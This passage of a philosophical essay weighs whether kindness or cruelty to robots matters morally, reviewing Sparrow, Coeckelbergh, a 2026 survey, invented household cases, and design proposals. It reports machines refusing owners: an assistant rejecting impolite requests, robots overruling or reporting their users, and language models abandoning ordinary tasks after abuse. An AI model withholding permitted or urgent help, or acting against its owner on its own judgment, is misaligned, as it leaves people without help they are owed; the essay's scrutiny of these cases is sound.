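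Miyahara and Shimizu also argue that a wise owner should be able to step back from her immediate impression that she is dealing with someone, and should keep in mind what led up to the machine's reply. LaMDA generated the claim that it had feelings after Lemoine asked whether it did. When the writer Janelle Shane asked another language model, GPT-3, what it was like to be a squirrel, its output described the experience as very exciting, and nobody takes that reply as evidence that GPT-3 is a squirrel.

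This is good advice for an owner whose robot tells her it is lonely. But Miyahara and Shimizu object to taking a machine's pleas as seriously as a person's, and an owner can say "thank you" without doing that.

### Coeckelbergh's reply

In *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, Coeckelbergh (2021) rejects the asymmetry. He says that even if people are quicker to condemn vice than to praise virtue, this does not make them right. Perhaps they ought to praise kindness more, including kindness to robots, because praise helps people become virtuous.

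This answers only part of Sparrow's first argument. Sparrow also says we have reason for our suspicion, because virtue is easy to fake and overlooked vice does more harm than overlooked virtue. Praise might well encourage a small child who strokes a robot rabbit gently, but praising an adult for it would be odd.

Coeckelbergh's more serious objection is that vice requires knowledge too. Someone who deliberately does wrong has to know what he is doing, how it affects its object, and why it is bad. If he doesn't know these things, he may have picked up a bad habit, but he is not vicious. So if a false belief about the robot prevents virtue, it should prevent vice as well.

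A torturer does need to know something about pain to carry out his plan, but a kind person must also judge correctly what is good for someone. A man who thinks cruelty is manly is badly wrong about what a good life is, and this mistake makes him worse rather than innocent. Sparrow can therefore accept that vice takes some knowledge and still deny that it takes practical wisdom.

Coeckelbergh also asks how much illusion about a robot is compatible with virtue. Someone might know that a robot is a machine but wrongly believe that it is intelligent, when a person is controlling it remotely. It would be harsh to say that one false belief rules out virtue, since people who are kind to animals have false beliefs about them too. Coeckelbergh is right to ask for precision, but Sparrow can provide it. The belief that matters for kindness is whether the recipient can benefit, and someone who is wrong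 about a dog's eyesight can still be right that it is hungry and would benefit from food.

#### Practising kindness in a simulator

Coeckelbergh next considers an owner who is kind to her robot as practice for being kind to people. She has no illusions about the robot and is pursuing a sensible goal, so she does not obviously lack practical wisdom. He compares her to a pilot in a flight simulator, who stays on the ground but learns skills she can use in an aeroplane.

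He is tempted to go further and say that she is already being kind. If she repeatedly does what kind people do, he sees no clear line between training for virtue and exercising it. Sparrow can reply that a pilot in a simulator develops real skill without flying any passengers to Rome. In the same way, an owner may be developing real kindness without having been kind to anyone yet.

A flight simulator is useful for training because it responds as an aeroplane would, so a pilot who makes a bad mistake sees herself crash. A robot that stays cheerful however its owner speaks to it is like a simulator that lands safely whatever the pilot does. The owner gets no practice at noticing that he has hurt someone's feelings and putting it right. Robots that imitate hurt feelings might teach him more, but they would also seem more like people, as would the protesting robots Navon recommends.

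Kindness also differs from flying because it depends on motives. A pilot who lands well only for the money is still a good pilot, but a man who is nice to people only for the money is not kind. A robot could teach him what to say to an upset friend without making him care about her.

#### Who decides what is real

Coeckelbergh thinks that the argument from practical wisdom depends too much on an agreed view of reality. Companies sell robots as "companions" and "friends", while critics insist that robots are machines, and each side wants others to accept its description. He points out that white men once denied rights to women and non-white people, among others, by claiming that these groups had different or lesser needs. He concludes that we should allow that we may be wrong about robots too.

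He also notices a tension in Sparrow's use of virtue ethics. Virtue ethics seemed attractive because it let people criticise someone for kicking a robot without first finding out what the robot is. But Sparrow also says that kindness must go to creatures who can benefit from it, which makes the nature of the recipient matter again.

Sparrow could accept this without giving up much of his argument. Kindness partly means noticing what others need, so it would be strange if the recipient's nature made no difference to it. The history of exclusion is a good reason for humility, but excluded people had needs all along and could say so, and we have no comparable evidence that a robot butler has needs.

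### Virtue as practice, habit and performance

Coeckelbergh has also developed a more social account of virtue. He thinks philosophers who write about robots, including Sparrow, focus too much on the individual. He borrows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's idea of a practice, which is a shared activity with a history and its own standards of excellence, such as medicine or teaching. People learn virtues by taking part in practices. When a child kicks a robot, Coeckelbergh would ask how people treat each other and their animals in the child's home, school and football club.

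Coeckelbergh adds an account of habit from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. People absorb the order of their society, often without meaning to, and their posture, tone of voice and gestures come to reflect it. Coeckelbergh compares this to dancing to steps that no single choreographer has written. On this view, virtue and vice are partly performances, so a nurse's care for a patient is in the way she lifts him as well as in what she thinks of him.

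This account supports the expressive claim in one respect. If a person's character is partly in his gestures, an onlooker who sees a man snap his fingers at his robot sees some of his character, without having to guess at a hidden state. The account also helps to distinguish kicks that look alike. An engineer who kicks a robot to test it is taking part in a practice with its own standards, while a teenager who kicks one to make his friends laugh is not.

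But the account also makes it harder to say whose character a gesture shows. Suppose a man grew up in a family that snapped their fingers at waiters, and he now does the same to his robot without thinking. The gesture may show more about his family than about him. Coeckelbergh does not think this excuses the man, since people can change their habits, but he thinks they will need help from those around them. It seems fair to criticise the man more if he keeps the habit after someone points it out.

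There is no settled practice of being a robot's master, so most owners will borrow manners from other practices. One owner may speak to her robot as she speaks to a waiter, and another as he speaks to his car. The same curt order could then express contempt when she gives it but mean little when he does.

### An experiment on praise and blame

Sparrow regretted not testing how many people share his intuitions, though his experience at conferences suggested that many do. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues tried to find out in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026). They wrote 40 short stories about people and robots, ten for each of the four cardinal virtues of prudence, justice, courage and temperance. Each set ranged from a very bad act to a very good one. In the justice stories, for example, Grace trips up a cleaning robot and laughs, while Emma shares her umbrella with a robot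 that must not get wet.

Wang and colleagues analysed the answers of 146 people, who rated how permissible each act was and then rated the character in the story on 24 statements about the four virtues. They plotted the virtue scores against the permissibility scores and tried several kinds of curve. A cubic curve fitted best, accounting for 50% to 55% of the variation in the scores. The researchers describe this curve as symmetrical, and conclude that participants praised kindness to robots as much as they condemned cruelty.

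The conclusion does not follow from the shape of the curve. Every cubic curve is symmetrical about the point where its bend changes direction, but that point may be far from the neutral point between good and bad acts. For example, if *x* runs from −3 for the worst act to 3 for the best, with 0 as neutral, and the virtue score is (*x* − 3)³ + 27, then a neutral act scores 0, the best act scores 27, and the worst scores −189. The worst act therefore lowers the score seven times as much as the best act raises it.

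The other curves are better evidence for the researchers' conclusion. If people condemned cruelty but gave little credit for kindness, the virtue scores should rise steeply among the bad acts and level off among the good ones. The scores did not level off much. A quadratic curve, which can bend in this way, fitted hardly any better than a straight line. For courage, it accounted for 49.2% of the variation and the straight line for 48.9%, and the results for the other virtues were similar.

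However, the permissibility scale may have hidden an asymmetry because it combined ratings of how permissible the act was, how right or wrong it was, and how much blame or praise it deserved. If participants were reluctant to praise kindness to robots, that would have lowered the permissibility scores too, and the line could have stayed straight.

The answers to the three questions were also only weakly correlated, with an average correlation of about 0.12 between any two questions. Researchers often use a statistic called Cronbach's alpha to check whether the questions in a scale measure the same thing, and they usually hope for at least 0.7. The alpha for this scale was 0.288. Perhaps this is because an act can be permissible without deserving praise, such as drinking a glass of water.

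The virtue questions were meant to measure four virtues, but the scores for the four were almost interchangeable, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.94. A statistical analysis found only one factor behind all 24 statements. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants simply judged whether the behaviour was good or bad. They also mention an old philosophical view that a person who has one virtue must have them all.

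The first explanation seems more likely. Two of the statements are that Sam sets challenging goals and that he fosters a climate of listening in his team, and sharing an umbrella with a robot is little evidence of either. Participants probably gave high marks to characters they liked. None of the statements is about kindness or cruelty, which are the subject of Sparrow's asymmetry.

Many of the stories also involve benefits or harms to people. In one of the worst, a supervisor ignores robots' safety warnings and a worker gets hurt. In one of the best, Eric spends decades finding out how to make robots last longer and gives his findings away. Sparrow can praise Eric for his generosity to robot owners. In other stories a robot cries or expresses gratitude, so some participants may have imagined a robot with feelings. Sparrow would not deny that people could be kind to such a robot.

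A fairer test would use pairs of acts that affect only the robot, such as tripping it and helping it up. The researchers could tell participants that the robot feels nothing, then ask how cruel or kind each act was. They should also include the same acts towards a person, because people may be slower to praise than to blame in general. Sparrow's view predicts that the gap between blame and praise will be larger for robots than for people.

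Even a good survey could not settle what virtue is. Many people once admired men who fought duels, and they may have been wrong to call duelling courageous. Sparrow's claim that we should not recognise virtue in kindness to robots is about how people ought to judge. If most people disagreed with him, he could no longer appeal to a widely shared intuition, but his argument from practical wisdom would be unaffected. In one of Wang and colleagues' stories, Zoe runs back into a burning building to fetch her robot's broken arm. They themselves note that risking one's life for an object may be reckless rather than courageous.

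### What this means for a robot's master

If Sparrow is right, a master has reason not to torment his robot for pleasure or use it to act out his contempt for other people, but he earns no moral credit for being courteous to it. An owner who followed Navon's model of the virtuous servant owner would be no more virtuous than one who gave plain orders. She would not be doing anything wrong either, unless she had begun to believe the robot appreciated her manners.

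It is less clear why the master would have a duty to refrain from cruelty to a robot. If such cruelty matters because it reveals a cruel character, a man does not become any better by hiding it. If he longs to beat his robot dog and holds back only because the neighbours might hear, his character is the same as before. Sparrow could answer that vice includes what a person does and enjoys as well as what he is tempted to do. A man who feels envy but refuses to dwell on it is better than one who savours it. Similarly, a man who holds back because he is ashamed of wanting to beat the robot has already begun to behave better.

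If Coeckelbergh is right, a master can also use his position to practise patience and consideration. Experiments have not yet settled whether this makes him kinder to people. Even if it does not, he loses little by trying, as long as he does not treat good manners towards the robot as a substitute for kindness to his family.

Sparrow and Coeckelbergh differ most over somewho has nobody else to be kind to. A lighthouse keeper, for example, might live alone with a robot for the rest of his life and treat it gently every day. Sparrow would say that the keeper never shows kindness to the robot, although he may well be a kind man. Coeckelbergh is inclined to say that the keeper's kindness is real. But Coeckelbergh also doubts that it makes sense to call a completely isolated person virtuous if nothing that person does can have any consequences, and the keeper's gentleness never affects anyone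 who can feel it.

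## What a robot's owner and its maker would have to do

Unlike the lighthouse keeper, most masters of robots live among other people, and they have to decide how to behave in everyday situations. In each of the three invented cases below, the robot looks somewhat human and feels nothing.

A man who lives alone asks his robot for his glasses. It misunderstands him and brings two wine glasses, and he screams at it for a full minute.

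A woman giving a dinner party orders her robot to crawl round the table, bark, and tell each guest that it is a stupid robot, and the guests laugh.

A father lets his six-year-old daughter order the family's robot around all day. She throws her toys on the floor to make it pick them up, and he never tells her to stop.

### What each view would ask of them

The defenders of the four views do not discuss these cases, so the table shows what their arguments imply.

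| View | The man who screams | The dinner party | The child who gives orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The master's role brings responsibilities | He should notice how often he does this, because repeated rages could make him domineering. | She should stop, because she is learning to enjoy her power and inviting her guests to copy her. | Her father should set limits and a good example, because bad habits go deep in childhood. |
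| An owner should act like a good master | He should ask again calmly, because a master should not shout at a servant in anger. | She should stop, because a servant is there to serve and a master should not disgrace him. | Her father should teach her to say "please" and "thank you", and remind her that the robot is a machine. |
| A robot is a tool | He owes the robot nothing, and nobody else heard him. | She owes the robot nothing, but she should not offend her guests. | Her father owes her a good upbringing, so he should step in if the robot is spoiling her. |
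| Nobody should be a robot's master | He should think about giving the robot up, because it gets him used to having an absolute will. | She should ask herself why she wants something to command. | Her father should have her do things for herself, before she comes to depend on being served. |

On all four views, the father should step in because his daughter is a person in his care. He can do this without believing that rudeness to machines spreads to people. Two researchers at Brigham Young University surveyed and observed 274 people and found little reason to worry that digital assistants make adults ruder to each other, according to BYU's *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* (2019). But a girl who never picks up her own toys is not learning to tidy up, even if she gives her orders politely.

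The tool view is the most lenient about the dinner party, since on that view the performance is objectionable only if it hurts a person, for example if the robot looks like a maid from the same country as one of the guests. On the other views, the objection is to what the woman is enjoying. She might reply that ventriloquists humiliate their dummies and nobody minds. That comparison is fair if her guests are laughing at the absurdity of a barking machine, but less convincing if the joke depends on watching something humanlike grovel to her.

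The views differ most on the man with the wine glasses, because nobody hears him. Navon's rule against raising one's voice in anger covers even a single scream. Cappuccio and colleagues are concerned with lasting dispositions, so a single outburst would matter little to them unless it became a habit. Bryson would probably advise him to have the microphone checked.

People with no philosophical theory to defend often give similar reasons. *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024) reports what 24 people thought about being rude to a robot that is itself rude. Twenty disapproved, mainly because it might affect other people or the person being rude. One said that with enough repetition, rudeness would "probably become a common behavior for you". Twelve also found such rudeness understandable to some extent, for instance because robots have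 no feelings. These answers show that both the virtue views and the tool view appeal to common sense, but they don't show which view is right.

### Role models or a user's manual

Cappuccio and colleagues would not want anyone to treat the table as a set of rules, because they think too much depends on a person's motives and circumstances, even when he violently destroys a robot. They imagine one man who collects sex robots to rape and torture them, and another who does the same things in a supervised programme to overcome his violent tendencies. They consider the collector almost certainly vicious but would judge the patient differently.

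They do think people can compare cases by asking how vivid and deep the dealings with the robot are, how closely those dealings resemble the same dealings with a person, and which habits they are likely to strengthen. By this test, the dinner party is probably worse than swearing at a stuck robot vacuum cleaner.

They also doubt that prohibitions would do much good. They think people become virtuous only if they want to, perhaps because they are self-disciplined, admire a role model or want the esteem of their friends. They would therefore offer guidance to the people who shape how others deal with robots. Makers and programmers would use it in design, employers and public officials in writing codes of conduct and standards of etiquette, and film-makers, script-writers and teachers in portraying life with robots. They think these people should follow the guidance willingly, and that nobody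 should censor what adults do with their robots in private.

Navon's manual gives an owner specific instructions. The man with the wine glasses can learn from it to lower his voice and ask again. Advice to follow a role model is less helpful to someone who has never met an admirable robot owner. Clear rules are also easier to teach to a six-year-old or print on a card for hotel guests.

But a manual cannot allow for every case. Under Navon's, the patient in therapy would be doing wrong, while an owner who says "please" with a sneer might still comply. Cappuccio and colleagues can deal with both cases, but they leave ordinary owners to work out much for themselves. They are also vague about people who ignore good examples. They say we may have to advise, admonish or even penalise someone who treats robots viciously, but not what to do if he carries on.

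A new owner could use both approaches, starting with Navon's rules and dropping some once he understood what they were for. Similarly, parents teach children to say "thank you" long before the children understand gratitude, and later expect them to notice when the words would be out of place.

### Who should answer for the master

Anyone with enough money can become a robot's master, so someone has to be responsible for how the master uses that position. When an owner screams at his robot, he is the obvious person to blame, and only he can tell whether he was just tired or is beginning to enjoy it.

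A six-year-old cannot carry this responsibility, so her father has to. He also chose to bring the robot home and decides when she may use it.

An employer is responsible for what happens to robots at work. Suppose guests at a hotel keep making its robot crawl. The manager has a reason to stop them even if she thinks of the robot as just a luggage trolley, because the porters have to watch and may wonder whether the guests would like to treat them the same way.

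The maker makes some of the most important choices before anyone buys the robot. In *Designing Virtuous Sex Robots*, Peeters and Haselager (2019) criticise David Levy for treating sex robots as neutral tools. Levy imagines a robot that constantly monitors its owner's affection and changes its behaviour whenever it drops. Peeters and Haselager say this sounds like a perfect gambling machine, one that keeps adjusting its rules to the player's desires. If the robot were a neutral tool, the risk of addiction would rest entirely on the user. They conclude that designers must also consider how their products will shape people's behaviour.

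This seems right, since a company can study which compliments keep its customers attached, and a lonely owner can't match that knowledge. But the maker cannot answer for everything, because a robot that can crawl under a bed to fetch a slipper can also be ordered to crawl round a dinner table. It is fairer to hold each responsible for what they control. The maker should answer for how much the robot flatters and defers to people when it leaves the factory, and the owner for what he orders it to do.

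Cappuccio and colleagues hope that makers will follow ethical guidance voluntarily. This may be optimistic, because good design can cost money. Peeters and Haselager admit that a sex robot able to refuse its user might be less profitable.

### Machines that ask for good manners

Companies have already tried to make people more polite to voice assistants. According to *Excuse Me, Robot* (Williams, Grollman and colleagues, 2020), Amazon first developed a mode in which Alexa carried out a request only if it included "please". After hearing that this would probably backfire, the company switched to having Alexa praise people who said "please" and "thank you".

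Google introduced a similar feature, called Pretty Please, in 2018. The Next Web's *Google Assistant puts an end to impolite queries with ‘Pretty Please’ feature* (2018) reported that the assistant would stay mute until the user asked politely. But *Happy Robot* describes the feature as a system of rewards, in which someone who politely asks for a five-minute timer hears "Thanks for asking so nicely" before the timer starts.

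Williams and colleagues doubt that rewarding the word "please" makes people polite. In English, "please" at the start of a request usually introduces a command, as in "please play that song", which listeners tend to find less polite than a question such as "could you play that song?" They suggest instead changing the phrase that wakes the robot to one such as "Excuse me", because someone who has just said that is more likely to go on with a question.

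They tested this with 30 students, who gave four food orders to the humanoid Pepper in a simulated restaurant. Half had to begin everything they said to it with "Hey Pepper" and half with "Excuse me, Pepper". The "Excuse me" group made an average of 3.73 indirect requests, such as "could you bring me a cheeseburger?", compared with 2.33 in the "Hey" group. This is weak evidence that the phrase made a difference, since the results were only about two and a half times as likely if it did as if it didn't. Hardly anyone in either group said "please". The researchers did not test whether the students would also speak more politely to people, a more important question that they left for later.

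Other researchers have tried rebuking people. Lange, Spliethöver and colleagues (2018), in *If You Ask Nicely*, had 20 adults use a speech assistant called Eliza, which refused impolite requests. Most gave in, and they said "please" significantly more often. But many said afterwards that Eliza was not entitled to politeness, or criticised its attitude or its refusal to help. Williams and colleagues suspect that people said "please" mainly to avoid the annoyance of another rebuke.

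A child who deals with such a machine might learn that "please" is only a password, like "bungo" in the experiment by Hiniker and colleagues. Her father can explain that people, unlike Alexa, like to have a choice about helping her.

### Robots that object or refuse

Navon's protesting robots would go further. In *The Virtuous Servant Owner*, he says his argument doesn't depend on whether a robot's calm objections would tame an owner who screams insults at it. But this matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to build such a robot. Navon recognises that the owner may get so frustrated that he "kills" the robot, but says this would only be switching off a machine.

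*Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025) describes a similar incident in a cathedral, where a robot with a female voice talked to visitors about the building. At the request of its stakeholders, the team had it end a conversation if people repeatedly strayed from the subject. When it did this to one group, a visitor called it "a whore". This was a single incident, but it shows that a refusal can provoke the abuse that designers hope to prevent.

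#### A sex robot that can say no

Peeters and Haselager propose a "consent module" for sex robots. The robot would discuss with its user what they were going to do, and would sometimes refuse or stop. They hope this would teach compassion, which they define as caring for another person without losing sight of one's own needs. They would train the robot on recordings of compassionate people responding to inappropriate behaviour.

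Peeters and Haselager have not tested the module. They suggest trying it first with people who have narcissistic personality disorder and are already in therapy, so that professionals can watch for harm. One danger is that the patients might just become better manipulators. Another is that a user could ignore the robot's refusal and so act out a rape more realistically than he could with a robot that never objected. They admit they have no solution to this, although they suggest the robot could shut down completely.

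The module also raises the question of when a machine may overrule its owner. Peeters and Haselager give the example of a robot that fetches beer. They think an adult may usually drink as much as he likes if he harms nobody else, but the robot might be justified in refusing if he is too drunk to control himself, or would be after another beer. It could estimate how drunk he is from his breath. A sex robot would find it much harder to judge whether a man was in control of himself, and harder still to predict how obeying him would affect him.

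They say a robot could refuse by explaining its reasons, telling the owner's family or therapist, or shutting down. Telling someone would worry many people even if it worked. A robot that reports its owner's drinking to his sister is spying on him in his own home, and it should do this only if he has agreed beforehand.

A robot's refusal may also hurt someone. Suppose a man having an asthma attack screams at his robot to get his inhaler. If it responds by asking him to speak nicely, he could die. Peeters and Haselager point out that it is unclear who would be responsible for such harm. In this case, the maker should bear much of the responsibility because it programmed the robot to wait for a polite request. Household robots should therefore keep giving urgent help however rudely their owners ask for it.

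#### Virtuous robotics

In *Can Robots Make us Better Humans?* (2021), Massimiliano Cappuccio, Eduardo Sandoval, Mari Velonaki and others call for a broader programme, "virtuous robotics", in which designers would create robots that help people develop morally. According to *To the future*, an article from the University of New South Wales, a robot could act as a mirror that makes a user more aware of what he is doing. It could also remind, coach and encourage him, but he would still make his own moral decisions and be responsible for what he did. Cappuccio suggests using such robots to help people control their smoking, drinking or diet, and to encourage virtues such as generosity.

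The article's example is Kasper, a child-size robot for autistic children and children with learning difficulties. Kasper says "that hurts" when a child hits it and "that feels good" when a child touches it gently. Velonaki stresses that Kasper does not replace the child's therapist, family or school.

Kasper gives children immediate feedback on how they touch it, but it falsely tells them that they can hurt it. This goes against Schwitzgebel and Garza's advice that a robot without feelings should not make people react as if it had them. Kasper could instead say that hitting hurts people, which would be true and might teach the same lesson. Researchers could easily compare the two versions by observing how gently the children later treat each other.

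There is little evidence yet that robots are good moral coaches. Sandoval thinks they cultivate virtue better than phone apps because they have bodies, but the only test the article mentions is his own use of exercise and meditation apps. Peeters and Haselager cite a more encouraging study, then unpublished, of people who worked on a task with a robot that sometimes made mistakes. When the robot acknowledged its mistakes and apologised, they laughed together and talked to each other more. So a robot's apology for the wine glasses might improve the mood of a household more than a reprimand for the shouting, though the study did not involve abuse.

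#### Annoying or manipulative

Many owners would find a robot that lectures them unbearable. A man who asks for coffee may resent a lecture from something he bought. Children seem less bothered by the idea. In *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (2023), 70% of the children who answered a questionnaire said it was not acceptable to be rude to Alexa. Asked what Alexa should do if someone was rude, 44% said it should tell the person to stop, and 39% said it should ignore them and say nothing. Some thought it should work more slowly if the person didn't apologise. But the children were imagining how Alexa should respond, and they might have felt differently if it had actually refused to play their favourite song.

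The charge of manipulation is more serious. A robot that says "you've hurt my feelings" tries to change its owner's behaviour by making him feel guilty about an injury that never happened. The company that wrote those words could use the same technique to stop him from cancelling his subscription. A robot that says "you're shouting, and I thought you said wine glasses" only tells him the truth. He would have even less reason to complain if he had asked for such reminders, as people do when they use an app to help them stop smoking.

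A decent design would therefore have the robot say only true things about itself and let an adult turn its reminders off. An owner who enjoys humiliating his robot will probably turn them off at once. Makers could prevent this by making the reminders permanent, but then every polite owner would have to put up with them too, for a benefit that no experiment has yet shown. A parent, however, could reasonably lock the setting for a child.

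### Models that end abusive conversations

The AI company Anthropic announced in August 2025 that two of its Claude language models could end conversations in its consumer chat apps. The feature was intended for extreme cases in which users are persistently harmful or abusive, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025). The company was highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status, but wanted inexpensive ways to reduce risks to their welfare "in case such welfare is possible". It said the feature was also relevant to its safeguards and to alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend.

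Navon wants a robot to object for the sake of its owner's character, whereas Anthropic lets a model leave abusive conversations mainly for the model's own sake. If the model can suffer, leaving might protect it even if the user learns nothing. If it can't, the precaution does little harm, because the user loses only a conversation he was using for abuse.

Other models also stop cooperating with abusive users to some extent. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, gave eight language models harmless tasks, such as helping with code or writing. Over five messages, the imaginary user went from a neutral request to frustration, insults and sustained personal abuse. Each model had 48 such conversations, half in English and half in Chinese.

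After the last message, Gemini 3.1 Pro replied in 24 of its 48 conversations that it would not continue, without offering any way to resume. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 15, Qwen3 Max in 13 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 10, while the other four models never did. No model gave such a reply in the first three messages, and only four of the 384 conversations had one at the fourth.

The models that never quit behaved very differently from each other. Claude Fable 5 objected to the user's tone in 47 of 48 final replies and said in all 48 that it was still available, but it did some work on the task in only seven. Grok 4.5 did some work in 44. Gemini 3.1 Pro never mentioned the user's tone and typically just said it would leave the conversation there.

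Guey and colleagues examined only what the models wrote, not whether an app closed the conversation. The abuse came from a script, so nobody could learn better manners from the replies. If the aim is to improve the user, Claude Fable 5's replies look more promising than Gemini's, because they at least tell him what he did wrong. A household robot could do the same while still fetching the inhaler.

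### When a person is steering the robot

A robot's owner may be dealing with a human being, because some makers of household robots use remote workers to steer the robots through chores that the software cannot manage. The worker may see and hear through the robot's cameras and microphones. If a worker was steering the robot that brought the wine glasses, the man was screaming at that worker. The woman at the dinner party may have ordered a stranger to crawl and call herself stupid in front of the guests.

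All four views should then agree that the owner can wrong someone directly, and the tool view would object as strongly as the others. Navon's rules would again protect a servant who can feel humiliated. The company would also have an employer's duties to the worker. It should let her mute an abusive customer or disconnect without losing pay, and it should refuse to serve customers who keep abusing her.

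Owners can meet these duties only if they know when somebody is there, so makers should have the robot show this clearly, for example with a light and a spoken announcement. Owners also need to know for their own privacy, because they might not want a stranger to see their bedroom.

An owner who can't tell whether a worker is listening through the robot, or will hear a recording later, has a good reason to be polite all the time. This is a better argument for courtesy than most of those about mindless robots, because it doesn't assume that habits formed with robots carry over to people. But it doesn't apply to a robot that never connects its owner to anyone.

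### What the law requires

A man who screams at his robot at home is unlikely to be breaking any law. Legal systems generally treat a household robot as property, so its owner may usually insult it, switch it off or smash it, as long as he doesn't endanger or disturb anyone else. Peeters and Haselager note that raping a robot is not rape in law, because the robot is neither a legal person nor sentient. Animal cruelty laws do not protect robots either.

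The law limits some of what a master can do. If the robot belongs to a hospital, a patient who wrecks it has damaged the hospital's property. A remote worker is a person, so laws on harassment and working conditions may protect her from the robot's owner. Some countries also ban sex dolls that look like children, even though a doll cannot be a victim. So the law can restrict what people do with a humanlike object, but this case is far more extreme than shouting at a robot about a pair of glasses.

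Cappuccio and colleagues leave open which prohibitions and sanctions would be right, and prefer self-regulation. Self-regulation is sensible for ordinary owners, because the authorities could enforce a law against being rude to robots only by listening to people in their homes, which would be worse than the rudeness. Laws for makers are more promising. A government could require a robot to show when a person is steering it, or require its maker to let owners turn off its flattery. Bryson could support both requirements, because they would protect people.
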